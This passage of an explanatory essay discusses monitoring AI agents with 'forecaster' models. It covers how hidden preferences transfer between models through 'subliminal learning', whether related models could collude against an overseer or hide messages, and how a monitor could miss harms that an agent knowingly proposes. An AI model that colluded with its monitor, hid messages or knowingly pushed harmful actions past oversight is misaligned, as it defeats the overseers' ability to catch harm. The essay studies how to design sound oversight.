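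A forecaster could also acquire the agent's preferences. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a language model a liking for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and removed any references to owls. A second model trained on the numbers came to like owls too. In their tests, this happened when the two models had the same starting weights, but not when their starting weights were unrelated.

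Later work shows that a common origin makes the effect much stronger but isn't essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the experiment with small open models that differed in controlled ways. They counted a student as affected if it was more likely than any comparison student to name the teacher's favourite animal. The comparison students had learned from a teacher with no favourite. The table gives results for pairs within the Pythia family, except for the last row, which covers pairs of one Pythia model and one OLMo model.

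| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median rise in the animal's probability among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different families | 14% | 2.5 |

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found much weaker transfer between different models than within the same one.

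Filtering the forecaster's training data would be a poor defence, since the numbers in these experiments had no visible connection to animals. When Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in the Pythia models. Transfer also occurred when the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each next word, a method developers increasingly use.

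*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) studied a simpler case, in which a small network trained on pure noise learned to read handwritten digits from a teacher with the same starting weights. Training made the student's internal workings more like the teacher's. When the student had several teachers at once, their influences cancelled out. If this holds for large models, a developer could reduce the risk by training the forecaster on the outputs of several unrelated models instead of the agent's alone.

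A preference for owls is harmless, and most of these networks are tiny by current standards. But developers often train small forecasters on the outputs of larger models, as Chen and colleagues did. If the larger model were the agent itself, or a closely related model, an unwanted preference could pass to the forecaster meant to detect it.

There is less evidence that related models would work together against an overseer. Binder and colleagues found that training a model to predict its own behavior did not clearly improve its ability to coordinate with copies of itself or hide messages in text. However, they tested models from 2024.

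### How much to share

Bengio recommends training the forecaster together with the agent, while Wiblin suggested preferring a weaker but independent forecaster. Which is better depends on where the harm comes from.

Suppose the grid agent foresees the harm in some of the harmful actions it proposes and proposes the rest by honest mistake. A separate, weaker forecaster misses half of the foreseen harms, because it lacks the agent's knowledge, but only 10% of the mistakes, because its errors differ from the agent's. A forecaster that shares the agent's network misses 5% of the foreseen harms but 80% of the mistakes. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for a real agent and forecaster.

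| Harmful actions the agent foresaw, of 10 | Let through by the separate forecaster | Let through by the shared forecaster | Let through if either can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 0.8 |

With these rates, the shared forecaster is the better choice only if the agent foresaw the harm in at least seven of the ten actions. So it suits a company whose main worry is an agent that knowingly does harm. But such an agent also gives the company the most reason to doubt the shared forecaster's honesty. The 5% figure assumes that the forecaster's reports reflect the information in the network. If they reflect what an engineer would believe, or if the forecaster has picked up the agent's aims, it could miss many more of the foreseen harms.

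Giving both forecasters a veto works best in every row, as long as they miss different actions, but it also blocks more harmless actions. If each forecaster wrongly blocks 5% of the 990 harmless actions each month, and they rarely block the same ones, the total number of wrongful blocks rises from about 50 to about 97.
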